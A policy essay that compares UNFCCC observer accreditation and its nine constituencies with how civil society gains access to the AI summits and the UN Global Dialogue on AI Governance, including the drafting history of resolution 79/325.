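# UNFCCC-style observer accreditation as a model for civil society in AI governance

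## Observers in climate talks and the forums that discuss AI

The United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) is the treaty under which governments negotiate over global warming. Non-governmental organisations can apply for standing observer status at those negotiations, and environmental charities, trade unions, universities and business associations hold it. They apply for the status only once but must request places at each round of talks. International meetings on artificial intelligence (AI) offer no comparable status. Host governments decide whom to invite to the AI summits, and the United Nations (UN) registers participants for its new annual meeting on AI governance one session at a time. The climate system is therefore a natural model for people who want civil society to have a more secure place in AI governance. Civil society here means organisations that belong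 neither to governments nor to business, such as rights groups, unions, charities and community groups.

### What an observer can do without a vote

In an intergovernmental negotiation, government delegations bargain over the wording of a text until they can accept it or give up. Only states decide, because only states can take on the obligations in the text. For example, the Polish government, unlike Greenpeace, can commit Poland to closing a coal mine, and it then owes the other governments an explanation if the mine stays open. An observer organisation is a non-state or intergovernmental body that may attend such a process without a vote.

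Observers in the climate talks cannot vote, but governments rarely vote either. The Parties (the states that have joined the treaty) have never formally adopted their rules of procedure. They work from a draft, printed in the UNFCCC's *Adoption of the Rules of Procedure* (1996), which gives each Party one vote. Admission guidance from the UNFCCC (2025) still rests on that draft. Because the Parties do not apply draft rule 42, which would have set the voting majorities, they decide by consensus, and a decision passes when no Party formally objects. The more important limit on observers is that they cannot block a text. They normally cannot propose one either, because the draft rules reserve proposals for Parties. The presiding officer may invite observers to take part in proceedings on matters that directly concern them, unless a third of the Parties present object.

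Observers can attend public meetings, and a footnote to the draft rules also opens "private" ones to them, at least on paper. According to the UNFCCC's *Statistics*, they can address plenary sessions in two-minute slots and submit written views when a negotiating body asks for them. They can also talk to delegates in the corridors, which requires no rule. Their role varies among the convention's smaller specialised bodies, so the same organisation could be an observer in one and a participant in another. In a comparison of those bodies, the UNFCCC reserves "observer" for groups that mostly follow the meeting and occasionally speak, "participant" for groups that exchange views with governments, and "member" for people formally nominated to contribute alongside them.

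### The climate convention and its nine constituencies

Governments adopted the Convention in 1992, and it took effect in 1994. Its 198 Parties are 197 countries and the European Union, according to ICLRC's *How to COP* (2024), a Russian guide to the negotiations. The Parties meet once a year as the Conference of the Parties (COP). Subsidiary bodies do much of the preparatory negotiating in smaller sessions, such as those in Bonn each June. A permanent secretariat arranges the meetings, circulates the documents and deals with observers. Delegates negotiate the COP's decisions line by line, and they occasionally produce a new treaty, such as the Paris Agreement of 2015, which binds the states that ratify it.

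An outside organisation needs both admission and registration to attend UNFCCC sessions. Admission is the COP's one-time decision to give an organisation standing observer status. Under the Convention, the COP may admit any body qualified in the treaty's subject matter unless at least a third of the Parties present object. Registration allows named people to attend one particular session and gives them no right to attend the next. UN documents use the word "accreditation" more loosely, but here it means a standing status of the kind that admission confers.

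By December 2021 the COP had admitted more than 2,900 non-governmental organisations (NGOs), according to the UNFCCC's *Non-governmental organization constituencies* (2022). The secretariat could not deal effectively with each of them separately. Nearly all of them belong to constituencies, the self-organised groups through which the UNFCCC channels seats and speaking time. There are nine:

- business and industry
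- environmental organisations
- farmers
- Indigenous peoples
- local government and municipal authorities
- research and independent organisations
- trade unions
- women and gender
- youth

The list of nine constituencies grew over time. Business and environmental groups were the most active in the early years and set up regular channels to the secretariat and the Parties, and other groups won recognition over the following two decades. Each constituency chooses one or more focal points, which are people or bodies that deal with the secretariat and coordinate its members. Joining a constituency is voluntary, but focal points propose names for the speakers' list, pass on early information and arrange meetings with officials, so an organisation outside all nine has much less information and access.

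### The AI forums

The AI summit series began at Bletchley Park in the United Kingdom in 2023 and moved to Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026. The fifth summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027*, and the United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026). No treaty underlies the series, and each host government runs its own summit. In August 2026 the Federal Council, Switzerland's cabinet, set the strategic direction of the Geneva summit and appointed Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to carry it out, as it announced in *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Governments negotiate declarations at these summits, but the declarations are political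 statements and are not legally binding. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the Paris declaration.

The UN General Assembly, which includes all 193 member states, created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025 through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Dialogue meets for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York, and covers only non-military AI. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post by legal scholars on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, calls it the first universal forum on the subject with a General Assembly mandate. Two Co-Chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary of each session. According to Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance*, a guide for civil society groups, governments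 do not negotiate the summary, which lowers its political weight, and the Dialogue will produce nothing binding.

The Dialogue's next session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, may come closer to a negotiation. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), the session's Co-Chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and the Republic of Korea, must also hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital cooperation, at which the General Assembly may also decide whether the Dialogue continues.

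The same resolution created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, not as representatives of a government or employer. The Secretary-General recommends them after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. Each year the Panel writes one report summarizing existing research and presents it at the Dialogue. The report must be relevant to policy but may not prescribe any. According to IISD, an institute that reports on UN meetings, the Panel warned in its inaugural report that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI. Governments do not negotiate policy in the Panel, so observers would have little of the role they have in climate talks. The resolution does let the Panel consult outside experts informally.

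### Legitimacy and accountability

People who argue for more civil society participation in these forums usually say that it would make the forums more legitimate or more accountable, but a reform can achieve one without the other.

Legitimacy is the acceptance of a body's right to make decisions, or the justified claim to that acceptance. Political scientists distinguish three kinds. Input legitimacy depends on who takes part, so a meeting open to all 193 UN member states has a claim to it that a club of seven rich countries lacks. Throughput legitimacy depends on how fairly the procedure runs, for instance whether the rules are public and apply to everyone alike. Output legitimacy depends on what the body achieves. A body can have one kind without the others. The climate secretariat assesses applications for observer status in order of date, which is a fair procedure, but organisations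 still waiting are not yet observers. A conference with fair rules and every government present can still fail to cut emissions. The Center on International Cooperation, in *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), sees this tension as central to the Dialogue, because the inclusiveness that gives it legitimacy also makes it harder for governments to agree on anything of substance. Observers most directly affect participation and procedure, and it is much less certain whether they improve results.

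An actor is accountable when it must explain its conduct to others who can judge it and impose some consequence. Suppose a minister promises at an AI summit that her government will pay for independent tests of powerful AI models, but a year later the budget contains no money for them. A rights group might ask the minister to explain this at the next summit, and the government might lose a vote in parliament as a consequence. An observer badge helps the group demand an explanation, but the group depends on voters, journalists or other governments to impose the consequence.

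Observers are accountable too. A focal point that decides which organisation gets a constituency's two minutes at the microphone is accountable in the same sense to the member organisations. They can choose a different focal point if the constituency's rules allow it.

### One rights group in two systems

A hypothetical rights group in Nairobi has four staff and helps people who live near data centres. It is involved in climate politics because of the electricity the centres use, and in AI politics because of what their computers do. In January 2027, it sets out to get a place in both the climate talks and the forums that discuss AI.

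To observe the climate talks, the group submits its documents through an online system. The secretariat reviews applications in a yearly round, but with its present resources it takes several years to answer, and sometimes six or seven, according to the UNFCCC's *How to obtain observer status*. The group may not get a final answer until 2033. If the secretariat finds the group eligible, it sends the name to the Bureau, a small committee of government representatives, which can admit the group provisionally so that it can book travel. The COP makes the formal decision, usually on its opening day, and has never refused an organisation that the secretariat recommended. Once admitted, the group keeps its status without reapplying and can also attend meetings held under the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement.

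The group still needs badges for each session. It nominates the people it would like to send, the secretariat tells it how many may come, the group confirms that number, and those people collect their badges. The group might nominate all four of its staff and get one place.

Organisations may be able to do some work during the years they wait for admission, because constituencies increasingly work with organisations that the COP has never admitted. The UNFCCC secretariat worries that this makes admission meaningless.

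Access to the AI forums is quicker to get than in the climate talks, but it doesn't carry over from one meeting to the next. The group could have registered online until 25 June for the first Global Dialogue, in July 2026, according to *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, a notice from CADE, a civil society alliance on digital policy. The United Nations registration page listed its categories as government, private sector, academia and "Others", and a rights group would presumably have come under "Others". The group must register again for New York in May 2027, and Global Partners Digital warns groups not to assume that taking part in one session guarantees a place at the next. Access to the Geneva summit a month later depends on the goodwill of the Swiss government, and access in 2028 on that of the Emirati government.

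Admission therefore takes the group years by the climate route and weeks by the AI route. Climate accreditation does not guarantee a seat, but it gives the group a constituency to speak through, a status that does not lapse when the conference moves to a less friendly country, and notice of every session, which the draft rules require the secretariat to send. This has some value for an office of four, because it can train one person to follow a negotiation over several years without wondering each spring whether she will be allowed to apply. But a six-year wait would suit AI badly, because the systems a group had applied to discuss would be long out of use by the time it was admitted.

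Organisations already inside the climate system are also dissatisfied. The secretariat concedes that as the number of observers grows, each gets less speaking time, fewer badges and less meeting space. Rachel Rose Jackson, speaking to governments for the Global Campaign to Demand Climate Justice, complained that meaningful space for "rightsholder constituencies" was shrinking while polluting interests gained influence over the talks. Hers is a campaigner's view, but she has taken part in the talks. Standing observer status might fix the problems in the AI forums, or it might bring in the crowding and marginalisation of the climate talks.

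## How civil society enters AI summits and the UN Dialogue today

Reported attendance at the AI summits has grown from about 100 people at Bletchley Park in 2023 to 600,000 in New Delhi in 2026. The UN's Global Dialogue drew more than 3,000 people to its first session. Civil society groups now get into these meetings more easily than in 2023, but they still complain, mostly because the extra access has given them little say over agendas or final texts.

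### Bletchley, Seoul and Paris

The British government wanted a small summit, and according to its *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), it would invite a few countries, companies, academics and civil society representatives who had already thought about the risks of the most advanced AI. About a month beforehand, Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur who helped lead the preparations, announced that there would be around 100 attendees. The technology news site DIGIT quoted him describing a rough split between cabinet ministers, chief executives of leading AI companies, academics and international civil society. An even split would have given civil society worldwide about 25 places.

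Clifford said attendance was limited because Bletchley Park is a small venue and the organisers wanted a tightly focused discussion, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). He contrasted the summit with large conferences such as COP.

The UK government published its guest list, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), on 31 October, the day before the summit opened. The list puts academia and civil society under one heading, so it gives no separate count of civil society bodies. That heading includes rights and research groups such as the Algorithmic Justice League and the Ada Lovelace Institute, but also the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights (an intergovernmental body) and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (which distributes British government research money).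 Industry has its own heading, under which UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) counted 40 "industry and related organisations", half of them with headquarters in the United States.

People without an invitation could send in views before the Bletchley summit, but this did not give them a place in the discussions there. The UK government held a question-and-answer session on LinkedIn and published a summary of its engagement with outside groups, according to its *AI Safety Summit introduction* (2023).

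An invitation did not guarantee access to every session. The AI Now Institute, a research group that criticises the power of large technology companies, was on the Bletchley guest list. A month before the New Delhi summit, it wrote that the summits were typically invite-only and that hosts had consistently kept the second day for closed conversations between governments and industry, with very few civil society participants in the room.

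The 2024 Seoul summit, which AI Now describes as a virtual event, is known mainly for the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises by AI companies. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) reviews how outside groups took part in the other three summits but describes no channel for them at Seoul. Two of its four authors work at the Global Network Initiative (GNI), which brings technology companies together with rights groups, academics and others. The other two work at the Centre for Communication Governance, a research centre at National Law University Delhi.

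France organized its 2025 summit in a more structured way, with a steering committee that included people from outside government and working groups that prepared parts of the summit. Both could in principle have given civil society a say before the agenda was fixed. Paris drew over 1,000 participants, many more than Bletchley, but Hickok and colleagues judge that the groups' impact varied and report that access to the main summit remained restricted. A French civil society group could therefore have spent months in a working group and still not been admitted to the main summit.

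### New Delhi

India opened its summit, held from 16 to 20 February 2026, to the general public. In *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, a Brookings Institution commentary, Alanoca and Okolo (2026) report 600,000 recorded participants. Their comparison of this figure with the totals for Paris and Bletchley is misleading, because Bletchley's 100 were invited guests at a policy discussion, while the New Delhi total covers everyone recorded at an event open to the public. We can infer very little from it about how many people had a chance to discuss policy with a government.

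The Indian government also created several routes for organised groups. It set up working groups and published their results online, convened expert engagement groups, and accredited events that outside organisations ran before the summit. This accreditation was official approval for a single event and gave the organiser no continuing status. Civil society groups also ran approved sessions inside the main programme and satellite events around it. Hickok and colleagues' organisations hosted one of these, which brought together more than 400 people from universities, civil society, companies and governments. The summit gave researchers and campaigners from Africa, Asia and Latin America more openings than earlier summits had.

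On the fourth day, Thursday 19 February, Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke before heads of state and senior executives. Hickok and colleagues report that civil society could not attend, as do Alanoca and Okolo, who draw on remarks at the summit by Alondra Nelson, a former director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Nelson welcomed the decision, the first by any host, to open the summit beyond invited guests. But she found it paradoxical that it kept civil society organisations out of the main discussions when the heads of the big technology companies were there.

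Neither account gives the organisers' reason. Security could explain why there were few places, since a hall full of heads of state cannot be open to the public, but it would not explain why executives got some of those places and civil society got none. The organisers could have vetted 20 people from rights groups and unions as easily as 20 from companies.

Nelson also complained that the summit coincided with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, which kept some people away. Nelson raised these points on the summit's only all-women panel, which the organisers had scheduled for the last session of the last day, in a distant room. A group can be listed in the official programme and still speak to almost nobody who can influence the outcome.

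More than 90 countries, including the United States and China, signed the summit's declaration, which formally recognises the value of involving different kinds of organisation in AI governance. Hickok and colleagues welcome its attention to access and to locally useful technology, but they fault it for not addressing human rights and for lacking any mechanism to track whether signatories keep their voluntary commitments. They also see a weakness in how civil society got its space at the summit, because the terms of inclusion "weren't negotiated; they were granted", so the host could withdraw them for a day.

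### The participation paradox

Hickok and colleagues describe a "participation paradox" across the last two summits, in which hosts increasingly invite civil society to speak on panels but largely leave it out of setting the agenda and making decisions. A digital rights group may criticise facial recognition before a good audience, for example, but its panel cannot change the declaration if officials have already settled it in another room.

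Part of this is unavoidable, because governments sign the declarations and so will keep the last word over them, as they do in the climate talks. The more serious complaint is that companies get more access than civil society, though they don't sign the declarations either. AI Now reports that executives regularly joined governments in closed sessions that few civil society groups could enter, and that in New Delhi they attended on the day when civil society could not. Hosts have a practical reason to include companies that train powerful models, since these companies can promise to test their models, which a rights group can't do. But this means that governments hear directly from the companies they might regulate and much less from the people affected by those companies' products.

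Amnesty International's *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices*, a statement from the close of the New Delhi summit, goes further. Erika Guevara Rosas, one of Amnesty's senior directors, said strong engagement with civil society and affected communities on rights concerns was "woefully absent from the start". This is easier to defend as a judgement about influence than as a description of attendance, which the working groups, the approved sessions and the event for 400 people contradict. Amnesty's main concerns in India were facial recognition, mass surveillance and automated welfare systems that wrongly exclude people. Hickok and colleagues also found the declaration weak on rights.

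AI Now asks whether civil society should attend summits at all. It argues that campaigns against the AI industry achieve most at the national level, or at the very local level for data centres, and that summits can draw effort away from them. It calls the channels for participation "often box-checking" and the way summits are organised opaque. It also worries that voluntary promises make the public think governments have dealt with a problem when companies carry on as before. Still, AI Now sees some use in summits as places to contest how people talk about AI. For example, the Bletchley summit concentrated on extreme future risks and set off a heated debate about harms that AI was already causing.

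A secure place at a meeting is worth little to a group if the meeting decides nothing, and following it still takes staff time. Standing accreditation would make attendance more predictable, but it could also encourage small organisations to keep going to summits they would do better to skip.

Amnesty, AI Now and GNI are hardly neutral, since organisations like them would gain from better access. The hosts also have a reasonable case. A conversation is possible among a hundred people but not among 10,000. A host that picks its guests can invite people who know the subject, do so within weeks, and avoid a long argument among governments over who qualifies. AI Now itself notes that observers have credited the early summits with getting governments to agree on the risks of advanced AI and companies to make safety commitments. Nobody can say whether more open meetings would have achieved the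 same.

India, by contrast, argued for broad participation. According to AI Now, India officially presented the summit as a chance to give the Global South a voice and to spread access to AI resources. Open attendance fits that aim, because students, small firms and local charities in New Delhi could see what governments and companies were proposing without knowing anyone in the organising ministry.

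A government can keep a summit small without choosing the civil society guests itself. Britain could have kept its limit of 100, reserved 25 places for civil society and asked the groups to fill them. The climate constituencies already do something similar when their focal points propose names for the speakers' list. Letting the groups choose would have taken longer, and they might have quarrelled over the places, but the government would not have decided which of its critics attended.

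Hickok and colleagues attribute much of the trouble to the summit series' lack of a secretariat, common rules and an open process for choosing hosts. Switzerland's role as the 2027 host was confirmed only at New Delhi, so civil society groups had 16 months to find out whom to approach, raise money and make their case. No body checks whether governments have kept the promises they made at the previous summit, so groups cannot easily use the next one to press governments on them. Alanoca and Okolo observe that the events researchers and campaigners organise around the summits have become more formal. These events give people left out of the main programme somewhere to meet, but they also make it easier for a host to leave those people out.

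### Plans for Geneva in 2027

The Swiss government has given its summit the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications lists civil society among the intended participants, alongside governments, international organisations, universities and the private sector. The list leaves open how many civil society bodies will come, who will select them and whether they can attend the sessions with heads of government.

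Preparations for the 2027 Geneva AI summit have at least begun early. ICT4Peace's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026) combines the results of two consultations that the foundation ran with GenAI Zürich, which hosts an AI conference. One was an invite-only roundtable on 1 April 2026 with people from government, universities, industry, civil society and international organisations. Two Swiss ambassadors, Thomas Schneider and Markus Reubi, moderated it with ICT4Peace's founder, Daniel Stauffacher. The other was an open call for written contributions, according to Digital Watch's *Report on Geneva 2027 AI Summit preparations available*.

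The two organisations prepared their findings for a meeting in Bern on 13 April, four months before the Federal Council set the summit's strategic direction. Outside views could therefore still affect the plan, whereas a panel at the summit itself would have come too late. But the most direct contact with officials took place at the roundtable, which groups could attend only by invitation.

At a meeting in Geneva straight after the first Global Dialogue, the Swiss foreign ministry and the UN's cultural agency, UNESCO, agreed that organisers must plan for outside participation from the start, according to Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). Alanoca and Okolo suggest that this would include choosing dates that do not exclude whole regions and giving civil society a role in designing the agenda. Hickok and colleagues fear that,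 partly because of cost and distance, fewer groups from poorer countries will attend in Geneva than in New Delhi unless the hosts make a particular effort.

### Registering for the first Global Dialogue

The Global Dialogue has a more regular procedure than the summits. For the first session, on 6 and 7 July 2026, each participant from an NGO, university or company had to upload an identity document and a nomination letter on official letterhead, signed by the head of the organisation or of the relevant department. The organisers then reviewed the request and decided whether to confirm it. The United Nations registration page listed the required documents but no grounds for refusal. After registration closed, the secretariat considered late requests case by case.

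People could not attend in a personal capacity. This rule makes it simple for organisers to check who somebody is, and it prevents thousands of interested individuals from filling the hall. It also excludes some people with direct knowledge of AI's effects. A data labeller who belongs to no union could not register alone, nor could an engineer who had just left an AI company over a safety dispute. Each would have needed an organisation willing to sign a letter. The climate talks have a similar requirement, because admitted organisations nominate the people who receive badges.

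UN material sometimes calls this process accreditation. CADE, the civil society alliance, mentions an "accreditation and registration process" for non-governmental participants in its notice of the session. The process covered only that session.

Much of the Dialogue's claim to openness rests on how it gathered views in the months beforehand. Structured consultations began in January 2026, according to the technology news site IT-Online, and took place online, by region and by theme. Governments, organisations and individuals also sent in more than 1,500 written submissions, which allowed people who could not register to contribute. Aneja and Gupta (2026), of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, report in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa and that civil society sent more than any other type of contributor.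 They also note that the organisers asked how the Dialogue itself should work. No summit host is known to have asked outsiders this so openly.

Civil society also spoke at the session, where Raman Jit Singh Chima of the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), a network of internet rights groups, gave a keynote address on the second day (APC, 2026). The speech was part of the "Dialogue of Dialogues", a plenary for governments and other participants held before the Co-Chairs' closing session. No comparable civil society speech appears in the accounts of the leaders' day in New Delhi.

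### How many people came

Published figures for the first Dialogue range from 2,200 participants to more than 4,200. The best available figure is "more than 3,000", from the Co-Chairs' summary, as reported in CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The Co-Chairs released the summary on 8 September, two months after the session, so they had time to check the numbers. The United Nations' *FAQ* now gives the same total, and both report delegations from 163 countries and more than 1,000 other organisations.

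The higher figures appeared earlier. On the first day, Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian Co-Chair, told journalists there were more than 4,000 participants and 1,800 entities, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), put the total at over 4,200 people from more than 170 countries. In October, EJIL: Talk! also gave a figure of more than 4,200 and cited the UN's FAQ page, so the UN may have since lowered the figure on that page.

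None of these sources explains the difference. Most likely, the early figures were for people who registered and the later ones for people who attended. Tammsaar could not have known on the first morning how many people would attend over two days, but he would have known how many had registered. The number of organisations also fell, from 1,800 to just over 1,000, which is consistent with many registering but not attending. If this explanation is right, more than a quarter of the people who registered did not attend.

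The lowest figure is harder to explain. GNI reported in late July that the Co-Chairs had spoken of 2,200 participants from over 100 countries. They may have counted only the people present at one time or on one day, but that is a guess.

The more serious gap for civil society is that none of these totals shows it separately. The "more than 1,000" organisations include companies, universities, technical bodies and international organisations as well as NGOs. A rights group cannot tell from the headline figures whether civil society outnumbered industry in Geneva, or whether African groups attended in significant numbers. The climate secretariat can at least sort its observers by constituency.

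### What civil society asked for

More than 40 organisations, including Access Now, ARTICLE 19 and GNI, wrote to the Co-Chairs during preparations for the first session. According to CADE's *Civil society groups call for stronger participation in UN AI governance dialogue*, they argued that governments had already promised open and inclusive discussions in earlier UN agreements, and asked for arrangements to fulfil that promise. They wanted clearer participation formats, dedicated support for civil society, and practical help for groups from underrepresented regions. They also wanted the organisers to show how contributions had affected the outcome, and to pass the results on to established meetings such as the UN's Internet Governance Forum.

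The organisers met some of these requests. Selected participants from developing countries received support to attend, and each thematic discussion had one Co-Chair from a government and another from outside government. But five civil society coalitions still found serious gaps. In Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), published on 31 July, they wrote that women and Indigenous peoples had too little representation and that governments and other participants had few opportunities to engage with each other directly. They also thanked the Co-Chairs and called the session an important start, a much warmer assessment than Amnesty's of New Delhi.

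Their nine procedural recommendations are mostly practical:

- The next Co-Chairs should attend the Internet Governance Forum and use it to consult on the agenda.
- The UN's human rights office and related bodies should have enough money to monitor harms from AI.
- The secretariat should help participants obtain visas, especially those from the Global South.
- Online and regional consultations should continue.
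- The Dialogue should build stronger links with the AI summits.
- Civil society, including groups that represent marginalised people, should get a fair share of plenary speaking roles.
- Speakers should receive explicit confirmation of their place, and at least two weeks' notice of changes to panels.
- Co-Chairs should ensure balanced discussion, and the organisers should explain their role more clearly.
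- People who cannot attend, or who attend but cannot speak, should have another meaningful way to contribute.

The request about speakers suggests that some of them learned late, or never learned clearly, whether and how they would speak. This matters little to a government with a permanent mission in Geneva, but two weeks' notice could decide whether a charity that has to buy a plane ticket from Manila attends.

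The coalitions also wanted the Co-Chairs' summary to call for a precautionary approach as the starting point for AI development, and for prohibitions or moratoria on uses such as biometric mass surveillance and social scoring. The UN's account of the summary lists four areas of "emerging convergence" among participants, which include human rights and the protection of children but not precaution or prohibitions. The coalitions may have failed to persuade enough governments, in which case the Co-Chairs had no agreement to report. But without the feedback that the earlier letter had requested, a group cannot tell whether the Co-Chairs rejected its proposal or never considered it.

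Participants at GNI's meeting after the Dialogue raised the same concern and asked for more transparency about how the agenda and contributions take shape. Aneja and Gupta doubt that this would be enough. They want formal ways for evidence from civil society and affected communities to shape the Dialogue's priorities and findings, and regional processes that meet regularly and have their own resources. They also point out that the Dialogue has no enforcement powers and that the United States was absent or only marginally involved. Even a well-organised observer would therefore have had little chance there to question the government with the most influence over the leading AI companies.

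These proposals resemble the climate model in some respects but do not adopt it. Neither the read-out nor CADE's summary of the letter includes a request for standing observer status or for constituencies like those at the UNFCCC. Aneja and Gupta ask the Dialogue to institutionalise participation but do not specify a status that organisations would hold from year to year. Hickok and colleagues look for lessons in internet governance, where the Internet Governance Forum and the UN's World Summit on the Information Society have long involved groups outside government. The five coalitions already coordinate their members' positions, much as climate constituencies do, but the UN has given them no formal role in allocating seats or speaking time.

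Civil society has no standing status, so it has to repeat many of these requests each year. The letter went to the Co-Chairs from El Salvador and Estonia, whose work ended with their summary in September. The President of the General Assembly appointed new Co-Chairs on 16 October, and the UN decides the format of each Dialogue separately. Egriselda López, the Co-Chair from El Salvador, told journalists in July that what happened between the two sessions would depend on her successors.

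## Choosing a forum that could grant observer status

Permanent observer status would spare civil society groups from repeating their requests to new Co-Chairs every year, but few forums can grant it. A forum needs a body that can adopt lasting rules, a permanent secretariat to apply them, repeated sessions, and a negotiation worth observing.

### Four conditions

Observer status carries over from one summit to the next only if it comes from a body that can adopt lasting rules. The Swiss government could promise 50 rights groups a place at every future AI summit, but the promise would not bind the Emirati government when it hosts in 2028. In the climate talks, the COP admits organisations, so a government that hosts the conference for one year cannot remove a critic from the list.

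A forum also needs staff to check that applicants qualify, keep the list of observers up to date and tell organisations about coming sessions. Temporary organisers can do this for one meeting, but their files and experience tend to leave with them. Even a permanent office may be too small for the job, as the climate secretariat's long delays show.

Permanent observer status is worth applying for only if the forum will hold more sessions. For a single conference, registration serves the same purpose with less effort. Repeated sessions also let observers compare what a minister promised one year with what she reports the next, which is their best chance of contributing to accountability.

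Finally, the forum should be one where governments negotiate a text. Observers who follow the drafts over months of bargaining can tell which government removed a sentence about surveillance and ask why before the text is final, which they couldn't do if they came only for the closing session. If a meeting consists only of speeches, outsiders can learn most of what they need from a recording.

Of the four bodies compared here, only the climate convention clearly meets all the conditions.

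| Forum | Body that can adopt lasting rules | Permanent secretariat | Repeated sessions | Negotiation to observe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNFCCC | Yes, the COP | Yes | Yes, a yearly COP and smaller sessions | Yes, over decisions and occasionally treaties |
| Global Dialogue | Yes, the UN General Assembly | Partly; several UN offices share the work | Yes, yearly, but the General Assembly may reconsider in 2027 | Not at the session itself, but in the 2027 consultations |
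| AI summit series | No, each host sets its own terms | No | Yes, as long as governments volunteer to host | Yes, over non-binding declarations |
| Scientific Panel | Yes, the UN General Assembly | Partly; it shares the Dialogue's support | Yes, one report a year | No, experts write the report |

The AI summits have no charter or fixed membership. Leaders of ten countries and the European Union issued the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), whereas more than 90 countries signed the declaration in New Delhi. A rule adopted by the governments at one summit would not bind those at the next. The summits are worth observing for their declarations, but governments would have to found an organisation, however small, before anyone could hold a lasting status at them.

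The General Assembly could give the Scientific Panel lasting rules, but observers might harm the Panel's report if companies and campaigners used their seats to lobby the experts over individual sentences. The Panel's Co-Chairs already appear before the General Assembly up to twice a year to hear views. A public call for evidence would be more useful to a research group than observer status.

### What resolution 79/325 provides

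The Global Dialogue is the most plausible candidate among the AI forums because the UN General Assembly created it by resolution and can change its terms by passing another. The resolution leaves open most questions about outside participation.

Paragraph 4 establishes the Dialogue as a platform "involving Governments and all relevant stakeholders", but does not define a relevant stakeholder or set a procedure for deciding who is one. The resolution gives governments no right to object to a particular group, which protects organisations in one respect. However, organisations have no right to attend either, and the organisers of each session use registration to decide who can attend.

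Under paragraph 7, the Co-Chairs identify the main topics and draft the summary. The first pair consulted widely, but the paragraph does not require any Co-Chairs to consult anyone about the topics or the summary.

Paragraph 8, which applies only to the second Dialogue, requires the Co-Chairs to take "contributions from other stakeholders" into account in their intergovernmental consultations on common understandings. A rights group can therefore expect the Co-Chairs to consider its paper, but it has no right to attend those consultations.

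Paragraph 10 calls for the Secretary-General to arrange secretariat support "within existing resources". According to the United Nations FAQ, this support comes from a joint secretariat staffed by the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO, the UN's digital technology office and the Secretary-General's own office. Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, point out that the UN provided no new money from its regular budget, so the Dialogue relies on voluntary contributions and support from existing organisations. These offices registered thousands of people for Geneva, but they have no funding for a permanent list, which would require them to review applications every year and hear complaints from rejected groups.

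Paragraph 12 allows, but does not require, the General Assembly to decide at the Global Digital Compact review whether the Dialogue continues. Paragraph 5 provides for an annual Dialogue with no end date, so the meetings would arguably continue if the Assembly decided nothing. However, the resolution names host events only for 2026 and 2027. If the Dialogue ended, permanent status that an organisation had won before the review would be useless.

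### What governments dropped from the drafts

Governments considered stronger arrangements before settling on this text. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations. The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which they issued in February, proposed connected tracks for governments and for everyone else. The first full draft, in March, opened the Dialogue to "all Member States, observers and relevant stakeholders". The word "observers" would not have helped most NGOs, because in the General Assembly it normally means non-member states and intergovernmental bodies, such as the Holy See and the African Union.

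Business and civil society both objected to the draft's approach. The International Chamber of Commerce warned that the phrase "intergovernmental and multi-stakeholder platform" could suggest two separate discussions (ICC 2025). In the *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue* from Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital rights group, civil society groups complained that a government-centric approach would break with 20 years of more open UN practice on digital issues.

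The first revision, in May, came closest to creating a body that could have run an accreditation system. According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, it included a "Plenary on AI", a subsidiary of the General Assembly that would have met twice a year and chosen the date and place of each Dialogue. The Plenary's tasks did not include admitting observers, but governments could have added that later. Under the draft, the Co-Chairs also had to consult governments and stakeholders when they wrote the summary.

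Three weeks later, the second revision, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), dropped both provisions. It also no longer named the UN offices that would act as secretariat, as CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* notes. Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) called the new draft "a clear regression" and objected that it limited outside participation to a single plenary segment.

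The first Co-Chairs were more open to outsiders than Global Partners Digital had feared. They invited governments and outsiders to lead the thematic discussions and, according to the United Nations (2026), received 366 expressions of interest from almost 200 people and organisations in under four weeks. The final resolution allows Co-Chairs to share the chairing in this way but does not require it, so their successors could stop doing so.

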